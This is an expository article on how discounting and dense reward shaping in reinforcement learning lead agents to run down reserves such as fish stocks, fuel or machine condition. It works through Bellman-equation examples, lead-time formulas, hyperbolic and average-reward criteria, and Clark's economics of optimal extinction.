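# How discounting and dense reward shaping affect agents' handling of delayed costs and scarce resources

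## Rewards, discounting and reserves: the basic terms and an example

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total of numerical reward. Researchers have used it to train game-playing programs, robot controllers, pricing systems and language models. Designers usually make a reward count for less the later it arrives, and they often add frequent small rewards because a program learns slowly when rewards are rare. Either practice can produce a program that runs down a stock of fuel, money, fish or spare capacity that it will need later.

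The program is the *agent*, and everything it acts on is the *environment*. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions* (Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues, 2021) describes their interaction as a loop. At each time step, the agent observes the *state* of the environment and takes an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the *reward*. In a fishery, the state might be the number of fish, the action this year's quota, and the reward this year's catch. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. During training, which can take millions of steps, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

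The standard mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026), its defining restriction is that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The state therefore has to include the level of anything the agent can use up, such as the fuel in its tank. Otherwise, a situation with a full tank and one with an empty tank could look the same to the agent but lead to quite different futures.

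### Return, discount factor and effective horizon

What the agent maximises is the *return*, the sum of its rewards from now on, each weighted according to its delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The *discount factor* γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. A γ below 1 keeps an endless sum of rewards finite. At γ = 0 the agent is myopic and maximises only the immediate reward (Nafi, Ali and Hsu, 2022, *Hyperbolically Discounted Advantage Estimation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*). As γ approaches 1, it becomes far-sighted.

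The weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1−γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. Practitioners call this sum the *effective horizon* and use it as a rule of thumb for roughly how many steps ahead rewards still carry weight. At γ = 0.99, though, a reward 100 steps away still has a weight of 0.37, and about 37% of the total weight lies beyond that point. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the horizon more strictly, as the number of steps needed to cover all but a chosen fraction ε of the total weight. For constant γ, that number is log ε / log γ, rounded up. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 5%, it is 299 steps, about three times the rule-of-thumb value.

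Both measures count steps, and a step can last a millisecond or a year, so a discount factor is hard to interpret without knowing how often the agent acts. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine* (2026) fixes the horizon in physical time and derives γ from it. If the horizon is 10 time units, an agent that acts once per unit gets γ = 0.9, and an agent that acts ten times per unit gets γ = 0.99. In one of the engine set-ups, this worked better in training than using the same γ for every action period.

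An example from *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that changing γ alone can change the best policy. The agent chooses once between two branches. The left branch pays 10 immediately. The right branch pays nothing at first, then 50 one step later and −50 the step after that, so its return is 50γ − 50γ², which is 0 without discounting (γ = 1). The right branch is better only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. Below that range, the 50 is discounted too heavily to beat an immediate 10, and above it, the later loss cancels too much of the gain. At γ = 0.5, the gain is worth 25 and the loss 12.5, so the right branch returns 12.5, compared with 10 for the left.

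The −50 is a *delayed cost*, a loss that arrives some steps after the action that caused it. Its *lead time*, the number of steps between the last action that could have prevented the loss and the loss, is two. A more patient agent can be worse for a designer who wants to avoid the loss. Raising γ from 0.2 to 0.5 makes the agent choose the branch that contains the loss, because the profit comes earlier and so starts to affect the agent's choice at a lower γ than the loss does.

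### Value and the Bellman equation

The *value function* V gives, for each state, the return an agent can expect from there onward if it follows a particular policy. Reward and value can easily differ. A fishing boat that catches every fish in the sea earns a large reward that day but moves to a state with no value, because there is nothing left to catch. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists confusing the two first among its practical pitfalls.

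Since the return is today's reward plus γ times the return from tomorrow, values obey the same rule. The value of a state under the best policy equals the best available sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of whatever state comes next. This is the *Bellman equation*:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · E V(s′) ]

where s is the state, a the action, s′ the next state, and E the average over the next states that chance might bring. Everything an agent could lose later by acting now has to enter its decision through the second term.

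Rawat works through an example of a machine that is either good or worn. Keeping a good machine earns a reward of 1 and wears it out with probability one half. Keeping a worn machine earns 0.2 and leaves it worn, while replacing it earns −0.5 and provides a good one. At γ = 0.9, the optimal values are 5.34 for good and 4.31 for worn. When the machine is worn, replacing it is worth −0.5 + 0.9 × 5.34 = 4.31 and keeping it is worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 4.31 = 4.08, so the optimal policy replaces it. An agent with γ = 0 compares only −0.5 with 0.2 and never replaces the machine. The two actions are equally good at γ ≈ 0.61, and replacement is better above that. The machine's condition is a resource that the agent uses up, and whether restoring it is optimal depends on γ.

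Dynamic programming can solve the Bellman equation directly when the designer knows the rewards and the probabilities of moving between states, and there are not too many states. Reinforcement learning algorithms instead estimate the solution from sampled experience, and the estimate can be wrong even when the equation has a sensible solution.

### Reserves, and rewards that come often or rarely

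A *reserve* is a stock in the agent's environment that its actions deplete and its later actions need. It may refill by itself, as fish do, or only when the agent gives something up to refill it, or never. Real managers also deplete reserves. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues present records showing that the stock of Argentine hake fell markedly between 1986 and 2014, while catches fell only in proportion to the stock. An agent they had trained on a simulated fishery would have set lower quotas in most of those years and eventually closed the fishery, though nobody can know whether the hake would have recovered.

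How often rewards arrive is separate from how heavily they are discounted. A *sparse reward* comes rarely, for instance only at the exit of a maze, and a *dense reward* comes at most or all steps. Sparse rewards make it hard to work out which earlier action caused a later reward or cost, a problem called *credit assignment*. Rawat ran several algorithms for 3,000 steps each in a small grid maze that paid 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, and moved the only gap in the wall after 1,000 steps. Plain Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated values for each action in each state and corrects one entry per step, reached the goal 3.5 times on average. A version that also updated its estimates from fifty remembered transitions after every real step reached it 52 times. The reward was the same for both, but the extra updates spread the goal's value back to the start faster.

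When learning this slow is impractical, designers often use *reward shaping*, which adds reward terms to make the task easier, such as a small reward for each step toward the exit. Shaping can change which policy is best, but some forms do not. A *reserve penalty* is a shaping term that reduces the agent's reward when its reserve is low or falling.

### Two objectives and two kinds of neglect

The *intended objective* is what the designer wants over the long run, such as a fishery that keeps producing or a robot that completes its rounds all year. The *training objective* is what the algorithm maximises, which is the discounted sum plus any shaping terms. Designers often knowingly accept a gap between the two. The agent in *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (2021) is meant to achieve a high average reward over time, with late rewards counting as much as early ones, but it learns discounted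 values. To handle the mismatch, its designers start with a short horizon and lengthen it by moving γ toward 1 as data accumulates. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* points out that for every effective horizon there is a task that needs a longer one, so no single fixed horizon can suit every problem.

An agent can neglect the future in two ways. In the first, neglect in the objective, the training objective gives late costs so little weight that running down the reserve is the optimal policy. In the second, neglect in learning, the training objective favours conserving the reserve but the algorithm fails to find the policy that does so. Both can produce the same behaviour, but solving the training objective exactly, where possible, distinguishes them. If the optimal policy also drains the reserve, more training will not help and may only make the agent drain it more efficiently.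 If the optimal policy conserves the reserve, the objective is not at fault, and the next things to check are the algorithm, its data and its exploration.

*Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) describes planning agents whose objective itself neglects late benefits. In two tasks, agents could make repeated observations before committing themselves, and only one agent's objective included a bonus for information. At γ = 0.9 the bonus made no difference. Both agents observed about twice in one task and six times in the other, because the effective horizon was shorter than the number of observations needed to resolve the uncertainty. At γ = 0.99 the agent with the bonus succeeded more often, by 22 percentage points in one task and 7 in the other. The tasks involve information rather than a reserve, but the same mechanism applies to anything whose benefit arrives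 late.

Both kinds of neglect occur in a fishery that Rawat simulated in runs of 500 steps. The largest catch this stock can sustain is 1 unit per step, and the rules cap the catch at 1.5. A myopic agent, which maximises each step's profit and ignores the stock, takes the full 1.5 and empties the fishery within about fifteen steps. It earns more than the optimal plan until then, but afterwards it can catch only what random regrowth provides. Its profit per step falls to about a sixth of the optimal plan's, and it finishes 753 units of profit behind. This neglect comes from the agent's objective, so more training would not fix it. A Q-learning agent in the same fishery has a suitable objective, with γ = 0.95, but still finishes 275 units behind. Other methods can get close to the optimum, since one that estimates the growth curve from data and then plans with it finishes only about 14 units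 behind.

The 275 units of lost profit include losses from experimenting while learning, and they cannot be used on their own to tell whether the agent fished too much or too little. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues trained a neural-network agent on a fishery whose optimal policy they could compute. The agent set quotas slightly too low and kept more fish in the water than the optimal policy would, yet its total reward was indistinguishable from the best possible. A learning failure therefore does not have to mean depletion, and finding out what happened to a reserve requires measuring the reserve as well as the reward.

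### The fishery example

Fisheries are a textbook case for this kind of problem, and a very small one is enough to work out most of the numbers by hand. Let x be the stock of fish as a share of what the water can support, so that x runs from 0 (no fish) to 1 (full capacity). At each step three things happen in order:

1. The agent observes x and harvests an amount h, which cannot exceed x. Its reward is h.
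2. This leaves s = x − h in the water.
3. The remaining fish breed, and the next step begins with a stock of f(s) = s + 0.05·s·(1−s).

Whether fish breed before or after the harvest is a modelling choice, as *Resolving the measurement uncertainty paradox in ecological management* (2018) points out. *Pretty darn good control* (2023) puts the harvest first, like the example here, and notes that treating harvest and breeding as separate steps assumes fishing does little to disrupt reproduction. The example also leaves out randomness, the cost of fishing and any fall in price when the market is full of fish, and it assumes the agent observes the stock exactly.

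The stock grows slowly when it is nearly full, because there is little room for more fish, and when it is nearly empty, because there are few parents. It grows fastest at s = 0.5, adding 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0125 per step. An agent that always leaves half of capacity in the water can therefore harvest 0.0125 at every step forever, and no larger constant catch is sustainable. An agent that starts with a full stock and takes everything collects 1 at once, as much as 80 steps of the sustainable catch, and nothing afterwards, because f(0) = 0. A stock that is overfished but not wiped out can recover, but slowly. If it is cut to 0.1, it needs about 45 steps without any fishing to return to 0.5.

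A designer whose intended objective is the long-run catch per step would want the 0.0125. The training objective is the discounted sum of harvests, and its Bellman equation is

V(x) = max over h from 0 to x of [ h + γ · V(f(x − h)) ]

Harvesting one more unit adds exactly 1 to the first term and reduces the second. The size of that reduction, the future value lost by using one more unit of the reserve now, is the *shadow price* of the stock. It equals γ · V′(f(s)) · f′(s), where a prime denotes the slope of a function. The agent gains by taking another fish while the shadow price is below 1, and by leaving the fish in the water when it is above 1. The discount factor enters the shadow price twice, as the multiplier γ and within V, which is a discounted sum.

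## How discounting shrinks a cost that comes late

A cost that arrives k steps from now enters the return with weight γᵏ. A single factor of γ changes little, but the factors multiply:

| γ | Weight after 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.000027 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.000043 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

Each row has roughly the same values as the row above, but at delays ten times longer, because dividing 1−γ by ten makes the effective horizon ten times longer. A cost of 1,000 due in 1,000 steps counts as 368 at γ = 0.999 and as 0.04 at γ = 0.99.

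In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox recommends putting γ in real-time terms by calculating how long a reward must be delayed for its weight to fall to 10%, which is log 0.1 / log γ steps. For self-driving software, which often acts every 100 milliseconds, that delay is 2.2 seconds for γ = 0.9, 23 seconds for γ = 0.99 and about four minutes for γ = 0.999. For an agent that acts once a day, it is 229 days for γ = 0.99. To keep the same real-time horizon when the step length changes, a designer has to raise γ to the power of the new step length divided by the old one.

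### Lead time

Suppose a cost of 1,000 is 500 steps away and a payment of 25 would avert it. If the agent can wait to pay until one step before the cost, it will then compare 25 with 1,000γ and pay at any γ above 0.025. If it has to pay now, the cost is discounted to 1,000 × 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 6.6 at γ = 0.99, so the agent keeps its 25. The cost is equally far away in both cases, so the difference comes from how long before the cost the agent must pay.

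Viewed from t steps before the payment is due, the payment weighs 25γᵗ and the cost 1,000γᵗ⁺ᴸ, where L is the lead time. The factor γᵗ cancels, so the decision is the same however far off the whole matter is. For a cost C and a payment p, the longest lead time at which the agent still pays is

L = ln(C/p) / (−ln γ)

With C = 1,000 and p = 25, this is 35 steps at γ = 0.9, 367 at γ = 0.99 and 3,687 at γ = 0.999. The number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the cost, so a severe cost does little to make up for a long lead time. At γ = 0.99, doubling the cost to 2,000 adds only 69 steps, and the agent would pay 500 steps ahead only if the cost exceeded about 3,800.

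Reserves that refill slowly have long lead times. In the fishery example, an agent that has cut the stock to 0.1 has to stop fishing about 45 steps before it needs the stock to be half full. A shortage 45 steps away has a weight of 0.64 at γ = 0.99 and less than 0.01 at γ = 0.9. A warehouse that can restock overnight does not have this problem, even if it runs out just as often.

### Losses that an agent postpones forever

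Sometimes an agent can choose when to take a loss that grows the longer the agent waits, such as an unpaid debt or a neglected repair. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, compare the rate at which the loss grows with the discount rate, −ln γ, which is about 1% per step at γ = 0.99. As long as the loss grows more slowly than the discount rate, its discounted size shrinks with every step, so the agent does better to wait. If this is always true, the agent postpones the loss forever, which they compare to runaway personal or national debt.

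An agent with γ = 0.99 that must settle a debt of 100, but can choose when, will keep putting it off if the debt grows by 0.5% per step. After 500 steps the debt is about 1,211, but discounted to the start it counts as only 8. At step 500 the agent faces the same choice with a debt twelve times larger, and it again prefers to wait. No settlement date is optimal, because a later one is always better. If the debt grows by 2% per step instead, the agent pays at once. For the best date to fall between these extremes, the growth rate must rise over time. If it starts at zero and rises by 0.01 percentage points per step, the agent settles after about 100 steps, when the growth rate reaches the discount rate of about 1%.

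Endless postponement also requires that nothing can force the agent to settle. If a creditor can foreclose or an engine can seize up, the agent faces a deadline, and lead time matters again. A charge for waiting can also stop the agent from postponing. Tannira and Bettencourt model dread, the unpleasantness of anticipating a loss, as a running cost proportional to the loss. If the loss stays the same size, the agent stops postponing once the running cost per step, as a fraction of the loss, exceeds the discount rate. At γ = 0.99, that takes a charge of about 1 per step on a loss of 100. A reserve penalty works the same way, by charging the agent now for a loss that has not yet arrived.

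### Why designers discount

Without discounting, losing 1 per step forever and losing 2 per step forever both add up to minus infinity, so comparing the totals doesn't reveal which is worse. Discounting avoids this problem and also helps with computation. As Bista explains, if rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, the Bellman operator is a *contraction*. The operator improves a guess at the value function by applying the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to it. Two guesses that differ by at most d come out differing by at most γd, so repeating the operation leads to the true values from any starting guess. Reducing the error to 1% of its original size takes at most 44 repetitions at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99. A future cost shrinks to 1% of its size over the same numbers of steps, so a lower γ speeds up the calculation but also makes the agent give less weight to late costs.

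Discounting can also represent a real risk that the task will end. If a task has a probability of 1−γ of ending at each step, a reward k steps ahead arrives with probability γᵏ, and the expected undiscounted sum of rewards equals the discounted sum. A designer can check whether that risk is realistic. For a delivery robot that acts once a second, γ = 0.99 would mean that it shuts down permanently after 100 seconds on average.

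The other reasons for discounting concern training. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that neural-network agents generally perform more stably with a lower γ, even when the task's objective has no discounting. It adds that discounting gives an agent a reason to reach its goal quickly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), which uses a default γ of 0.99, found that higher values helped with long-horizon planning but made learning less stable.

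*Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) calls discounting a kind of mathematical hack. It says discounting may suit highly unpredictable settings such as financial markets, but warns that in robotics the discounted cost can differ dangerously from the true cost. Part of the danger is that discounting gives an endless loss a finite total. At γ = 0.99, losing 1 unit per step forever has a discounted cost of only 100, so a robot minimizing discounted cost would not make a single repair that costs 120 and stops the loss. For tasks with a reachable goal, the paper's simpler fix is an action that ends the task and stops further costs, which makes the undiscounted sum finite.

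### When convenience sets the objective

Knox calls a reward function aligned if it ranks outcomes, and gambles between them, in the same order as the person the agent works for. The discount factor, γ, affects this ranking. In Knox's example, an agent chooses between two loops and repeats its choice forever. The first loop gives a reward of 1 and then 0, and the second gives 0 and then 2. The second gives twice as much reward per lap, but the first is optimal whenever γ is below 0.5. Choosing γ to make training run smoothly can therefore make the wrong loop optimal.

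Knox proposes keeping two discount factors separate. One is part of the problem and determines how designers judge a policy. The other is a setting of the learning algorithm, and Knox reports that it is usually at most 0.99 in papers that train neural networks. The agent may still learn with a short horizon, but its designers can then see how much this harms its performance. If they scored the agent with the training discount factor, a late cost that no longer affected its decisions would not affect its score either.

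For tasks that end, Knox advises leaving discounting out of the problem, because people do not judge outcomes by exponential discounting and undiscounted totals are easier to understand. Without discounting, an agent can still have a reason to hurry. If it receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches the goal, its total is minus the number of steps it takes. For tasks that never end, Knox calls discounting a "seemingly necessary evil".

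Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, asks whether rational preferences have to take the form of a fixed γ at all. He starts from seven axioms. Four are the standard ones of expected utility theory. The fifth makes an agent indifferent between policies that produce identical behaviour, and the sixth requires its preferences between plans to stay the same before and after it takes an action. The seventh requires that switching to a different policy matters less and less the later the switch comes. From these he derives

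U(s, a) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) · E U(s′)

where U is utility. This looks like the Bellman equation, except that the discount Γ can vary with the state and action. It can even exceed 1 at some steps, as long as the distant future is discounted in the end. Earlier work had ruled out values above 1, arguing that an agent could repeat such a step until utility grew without limit. Pitis replies that some steps cannot repeat endlessly, just as a chess player cannot keep making the same opening move. His result allows a designer to set Γ to 1 on the steps between a maintenance decision and the breakdown it prevents, so that the breakdown keeps its full weight.

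A fixed γ cannot represent all the preferences these axioms allow. In Pitis's example, an agent walks forever along one of three paths on a cliff and can jump down to a lower path but cannot climb back. The designer values staying on the low path at 100, the high path at 50 and the middle path at 0. When Pitis fits a three-state model with γ = 0.9 to the best policy, the model assigns −30 to the high path and −20 to the middle path, reversing the designer's order for those two.

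The best policy alone is easier to reproduce. For any γ below 1, Pitis proves that exactly one reward function gives the right optimal policy and the right utilities for it:

R(s, a) = U*(s, a) − γ · E U*(s′)

where U* is utility under the best policy. The lower γ is, the more of the future loss the reward has to include at the moment of acting. At γ = 0 it has to include all of it. In principle, then, a designer can make up for a short horizon by changing the reward. In practice the formula requires U*, which the designer usually does not know, and it can still rank policies that fall short of the best in the wrong order. That matters because training often ends with such a policy. Small errors in γ matter too. Pitis points out that going from 0.990 to 0.991 raises the value of a constant endless reward by more than 10%.

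### Hyperbolic discounting

Behavioural studies find that people's discounting fits a *hyperbolic* curve, 1/(1 + ct), better than an exponential one, where t is the delay and c sets how steep the curve is. The hyperbolic curve falls fast at first and then slowly. With c = 0.01, it starts falling at about the same rate as an exponential curve with γ = 0.99, but a cost 500 steps away keeps a sixth of its weight. The cost of 1,000 then counts as 167 instead of 6.6, so the agent makes the payment of 25.

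A drawback of hyperbolic discounting is *preference reversal*, in which the agent plans to pay to prevent a late cost but decides against it by the time the payment is due. Suppose the payment is 200 instead of 25, still due 500 steps before the cost. When the payment is 500 steps away, it weighs 33 and the cost weighs 91, so the agent plans to pay. When the payment is 25 steps away, both weigh 160. After that the payment weighs more, and when it falls due the agent compares 200 with 167 and does not pay. An exponential agent with γ = 0.99 would never have planned to pay. Hyperbolic discounting gives a late cost more weight, but the agent may still keep planning to prevent it and never do so.

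The hyperbolic curve can also come from uncertainty about risk. In *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*, Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025) explain that a known, constant risk of the task ending gives exponential discounting, while an unknown risk with an exponential distribution of mean c gives 1/(1 + ct). *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) derives how the risk estimate changes over time: the longer the task has lasted, the lower the risk probably is. An agent that kept this lower estimate would accept the cost of 200, because after the first 500 steps it would count the delayed cost as about 545. The reversal happens when the agent restarts the original curve at every decision.

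Hyperbolic discounting also does not satisfy the standard Bellman equation, so standard algorithms do not apply directly. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) approximates hyperbolic values by averaging values learned with several γs. Modelling hyperbolic discounting does not always improve performance. Moore and colleagues simulated software that nudges people towards a goal, using simulated people who discounted hyperbolically. When the software had to learn how its environment worked as it went along, it did better if it modelled these people with a well-chosen fixed γ than with hyperbolic discounting. The test problems were small, and the finding concerns predicting other agents, not managing a reserve.

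### Average reward and Blackwell optimality

*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) argues that in tasks that never end, designers should maximise average reward per step instead of discounted reward. If an algorithm can choose an action for each state separately, one policy can be best from every state. A neural network may not be able to represent that policy, and the policies it can represent may rank differently depending on the starting state. Discounted values then do not determine which policy is best overall. Averaging over starting states would give a single ranking, but Knox objects that this gives most weight to the early part of the task. If an agent starts with a full reserve but spends most of an endless task with a low one, the time with a low reserve would hardly count.

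Average reward gives a recurring cost its full weight, however long the delay before it arrives. A loss of 1,000 every 600 steps lowers the average by 1.67 per step, while a payment of 25 every 600 steps lowers it by 0.04, so the agent pays. A one-time loss has no effect on the average. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) explains that the criterion ignores any reward collected in a finite time. An agent would therefore be indifferent between paying 25 once and losing 1,000 once. In the fishery example, an agent could cut the stock to 0.1, let it recover and then harvest sustainably forever, and its average would be the same as if it had never overfished.

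Only permanent damage lowers the average, sometimes abruptly. Starting from a full stock, a fixed catch of 0.0125 can continue forever, but a fixed catch of 0.0126 empties the fishery after about 1,300 steps, so its average is zero. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that such jumps can make it inefficient to improve a policy by small adjustments, which is how many learning algorithms work.

A stricter criterion, *Blackwell optimality*, requires a policy to be optimal for every γ close enough to 1. Such a policy maximizes average reward and also takes one-off costs into account. Paying 25 to avert a loss of 1,000 that would come 500 steps later is better at every γ above 0.993, so a Blackwell-optimal policy pays. It also immediately settles the debt that grows by 0.5% per step, since waiting increases the discounted debt at every γ above about 0.995.

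Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that every problem with finitely many states and actions has a threshold, the *Blackwell discount factor*, above which any optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal. The threshold is about 0.61 in the machine-replacement example and 0.72 in the example with two branches, but it is hard to find in general. Grand-Clément and Petrik also show that the better of two policies can switch back and forth any number of times as γ rises, so a policy that is optimal at 0.9 and 0.99 may not be optimal at 0.999. They give a formula for a γ that is always high enough. In the machine-replacement example, the formula gives a γ within about 4 × 10⁻²³ of 1, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to exactly 1.

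*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) recommends a γ above the threshold but not so close to 1 that rounding could leave a policy that satisfies only a weaker criterion, such as average reward. Even then, an algorithm has to tell the best action from the others. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) notes that raising γ towards 1 works best when the best action is much better than the next best, and that this gap can disappear over long horizons.

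## When exhausting a reserve is the optimal policy

An agent can solve its training objective exactly and still empty a reserve. Leaving a unit of stock unused is an investment, and the agent has no reason to make it if the return is too low. Suppose a unit earns the same reward whenever the agent uses it. If the agent leaves s units behind, the next step begins with f(s), so one extra unit left behind adds f′(s) units. Their reward counts γ times as much as a reward now, so leaving the extra unit pays only if

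γ · f′(s) > 1

A stock that grows by 3% per step passes this test at γ = 0.99, where 1.03 × 0.99 is about 1.02, but fails it at γ = 0.95, where the product is about 0.98.

Tannira and Bettencourt derive the test from the Bellman equation, as a special case of a rule that also covers diminishing rewards. Let R(h) be the reward for using h units. At the best h, one more unit used now earns R′(h) and costs the shadow price, γ · f′(s) · V′(next stock). An extra unit in the next stock is worth what the agent would earn by using it then, so V′(next stock) equals R′ at the next step's h. Substituting gives

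R′(h now) = γ · f′(s) · R′(h next)

If every unit earns the same reward, the two R′ terms cancel and the condition becomes γ · f′(s) = 1. The agent leaves behind the stock s that satisfies this condition. If the stock grows too slowly for any s to satisfy it, the agent leaves nothing.

A reserve that does not grow, such as fuel in a tank, has f′(s) = 1 and fails the test at every γ below 1. The agent keeps a unit only if using it later will yield more reward. Tannira and Bettencourt connect this to Hotelling's rule in economics, under which a mine owner leaves ore in the ground only while the profit per unit rises at least as fast as the discount rate. At γ = 0.99, saving a unit of fuel for 100 steps is worthwhile only if it will then yield at least 2.7 times the reward it would yield now.

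Diminishing rewards slow the depletion but do not stop it. In one of Tannira and Bettencourt's examples, the reward is the logarithm of the amount used, and the stock multiplies by a fixed factor A at each step. The optimal agent uses a share 1−γ of its stock at each step, so the stock is multiplied by γA. With A = 1.05, the stock grows at γ = 0.99, halves about every 277 steps at γ = 0.95, and halves about every 12 steps at γ = 0.9. The agent never empties the stock, because it would then have nothing left to use and its reward would be minus infinity. With a constant reward per unit, the agent would instead use everything at once if γA is below 1 and never use anything if γA is above 1.

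### Solving the fishery example

Fish stocks grow more slowly as they fill the water, so the fishery example can have an answer between those extremes. At step t, the agent finds a stock xₜ, leaves sₜ and harvests the difference. The next stock is f(sₜ). Putting these into the return and collecting the terms that contain each sₜ gives

return = x₀ + Σ γᵗ · [ γ · f(sₜ) − sₜ ]

The first term, x₀, is what the agent would earn by taking the whole stock immediately. Each bracket is the gain or loss from leaving sₜ in the water for one step, where the agent gives up sₜ now and has f(sₜ) at the next step, discounted once. Each bracket depends only on sₜ, so the best plan is to leave the amount that maximizes the bracket at every step. The bracket's slope is zero where f′(s) = 1/γ. Since f′(s) = 1.05 − 0.1s, the solution is s = 10.5 − 10/γ.

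| γ | Stock left in the water | Catch per step afterwards | Share of the largest sustainable catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.49 | 0.0125 | almost 100% |
| 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.0120 | 96% |
| 0.97 | 0.19 | 0.0077 | 62% |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

If the stock starts above this level, the agent fishes it down to the level in a single step. If the stock starts below it, the agent doesn't fish until the stock recovers, which takes about 36 steps from a stock of 0.1 at γ = 0.99.

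The formula reaches zero at γ = 1/1.05, or about 0.952. Comparing plans at γ = 0.95 confirms the result. Taking the full stock at once earns 1. Keeping half of it earns 0.5 now and 0.0125 at every later step, for a discounted total of 0.5 + 0.0125 × 0.95/0.05 = 0.7375. Keeping only a tenth returns 0.9855. No other plan can return more than 1, because fish never multiply by more than 1.05 in a step and 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, which makes the bracket negative for any stock above zero.

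At γ = 0.95, each fish left in the water loses at least 0.25% of its discounted value per step. Even when the loss is that small, the optimal policy takes every fish, because the agent earns no extra reward for spreading its harvest over time. Without discounting, an agent that kept half the stock would need 40 steps to catch up with one that took every fish, and would stay ahead from then on. At γ = 0.99, keeping half the stock returns about 1.74, and the optimal plan returns about 1.79.

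In *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty*, Barfuss and Mann (2022) use a similar model to study learning agents. They divide a logistically growing stock into a few levels and let an agent harvest nothing, a small amount or a large amount. In most states the large harvest gives a larger immediate reward, so the optimal policy depends on γ. Two differences from the fishery example favour conservation. An empty stock can regrow, and a harvest yields only 10% of its usual reward if the stock is empty before or after it.

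### Clark's argument about extinction

Economists reached the same rule decades ago. Clark (1973) argued in *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species*, and in a *Science* article the same year, that a rational sole owner could, under certain conditions, profit most by fishing a stock to extinction. *On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries Economics* (Munro and Sumaila, 2015) reports that a 1962 study of Pacific halibut had concluded that a private sole owner would never push the stock below the level with the largest sustainable catch, however high the owner's discount rate. On that view, competition between boats caused overfishing, and exclusive ownership would cure it. *The Economics of Extinction Revisited and Revised* (Swanson, 1994) credits Clark's work with the framework used in most later analysis of the subject.

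Munro and Sumaila make the argument in continuous time. Let F(x) be the growth per unit of time of a stock of size x, δ the discount rate, and r the growth rate of a very small stock, which is the species' maximum. If the cost of catching a fish does not depend on the size of the stock, the owner keeps the stock at the level where F′(x) = δ. F′(x) never exceeds r, so no such level exists if δ is greater than r. Extinction is then optimal, provided the last fish is worth more than it costs to catch.

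In the fishery example, r is 0.05 and the discount rate per step, δ, is 1/γ − 1, so the condition δ > r gives the same threshold of γ = 0.952. Munro and Sumaila mention in a footnote that Clark's more rigorous condition is δ > 2r, which would lower the threshold to about 0.909. But the example has no fishing costs, and the rearranged return proves that 0.952 is correct there.

Fishing costs can protect a stock, because scarce fish are usually harder to find. Suppose that in the fishery example each unit caught from a stock of x costs 0.1/x. Fishing then loses money when the stock is below 0.1. At γ = 0.95, the best stock to leave rises from zero to about 0.24. This is well above 0.1 because a larger stock also lowers the cost of future catches.

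Sinn (1982) argues in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction* that if the cost of catching a fish rises without limit as the stock shrinks, some stock is always worth preserving, even for a species that grows very slowly. Sinn adds that this assumption fits fish scattered across an ocean better than fish that swim in dense shoals, such as the Peruvian anchovy, which may remain easy to catch until the last haul. Many reserves that artificial agents manage are more like the anchovy, because the last unit of money or battery charge is usually as easy to spend as the first.

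Researchers disagree about how often real fisheries meet Clark's conditions. The University of Washington's *Contrarian approach could mean more fish* (2007) presented research by Grafton, Kompas and Hilborn as contrary to Clark's conclusion. According to Munro and Sumaila, the three claimed to have evidence that the most profitable stocks are in practice larger than those giving the largest sustainable catch, and that high discount rates pose no threat of extinction.

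Clark and his colleagues replied with a criterion for when extinction can be optimal. They assume the catch is proportional to Eᵅxᵝ, where E is fishing effort and x is the size of the fish stock. If α + β is greater than 1, extinction is never optimal, whatever the discount rate. If the sum is 1 or less, some combination of prices, costs and discount rates makes extinction optimal. Grafton and colleagues' own estimates for one of their fisheries gave a sum of exactly 1. The disagreement is about how fishing costs change when fish are scarce, so it does not affect the rule for a reserve whose last unit is as easy to use as its first. There is also little data on the discount rate, the other half of the comparison. Teh, Teh and colleagues (2013), in *Time discounting and the overexploitation of coral reefs*, point out that reef fishers' discount rates are largely unknown, although reef fisheries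 are heavily overexploited around the world.

Other work shows that the starting stock can matter as well as the discount rate:

- Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, studied benefits that are not proportional to the harvest. They found that a discount rate above the growth rate makes extinction optimal only if the stock is small to begin with.
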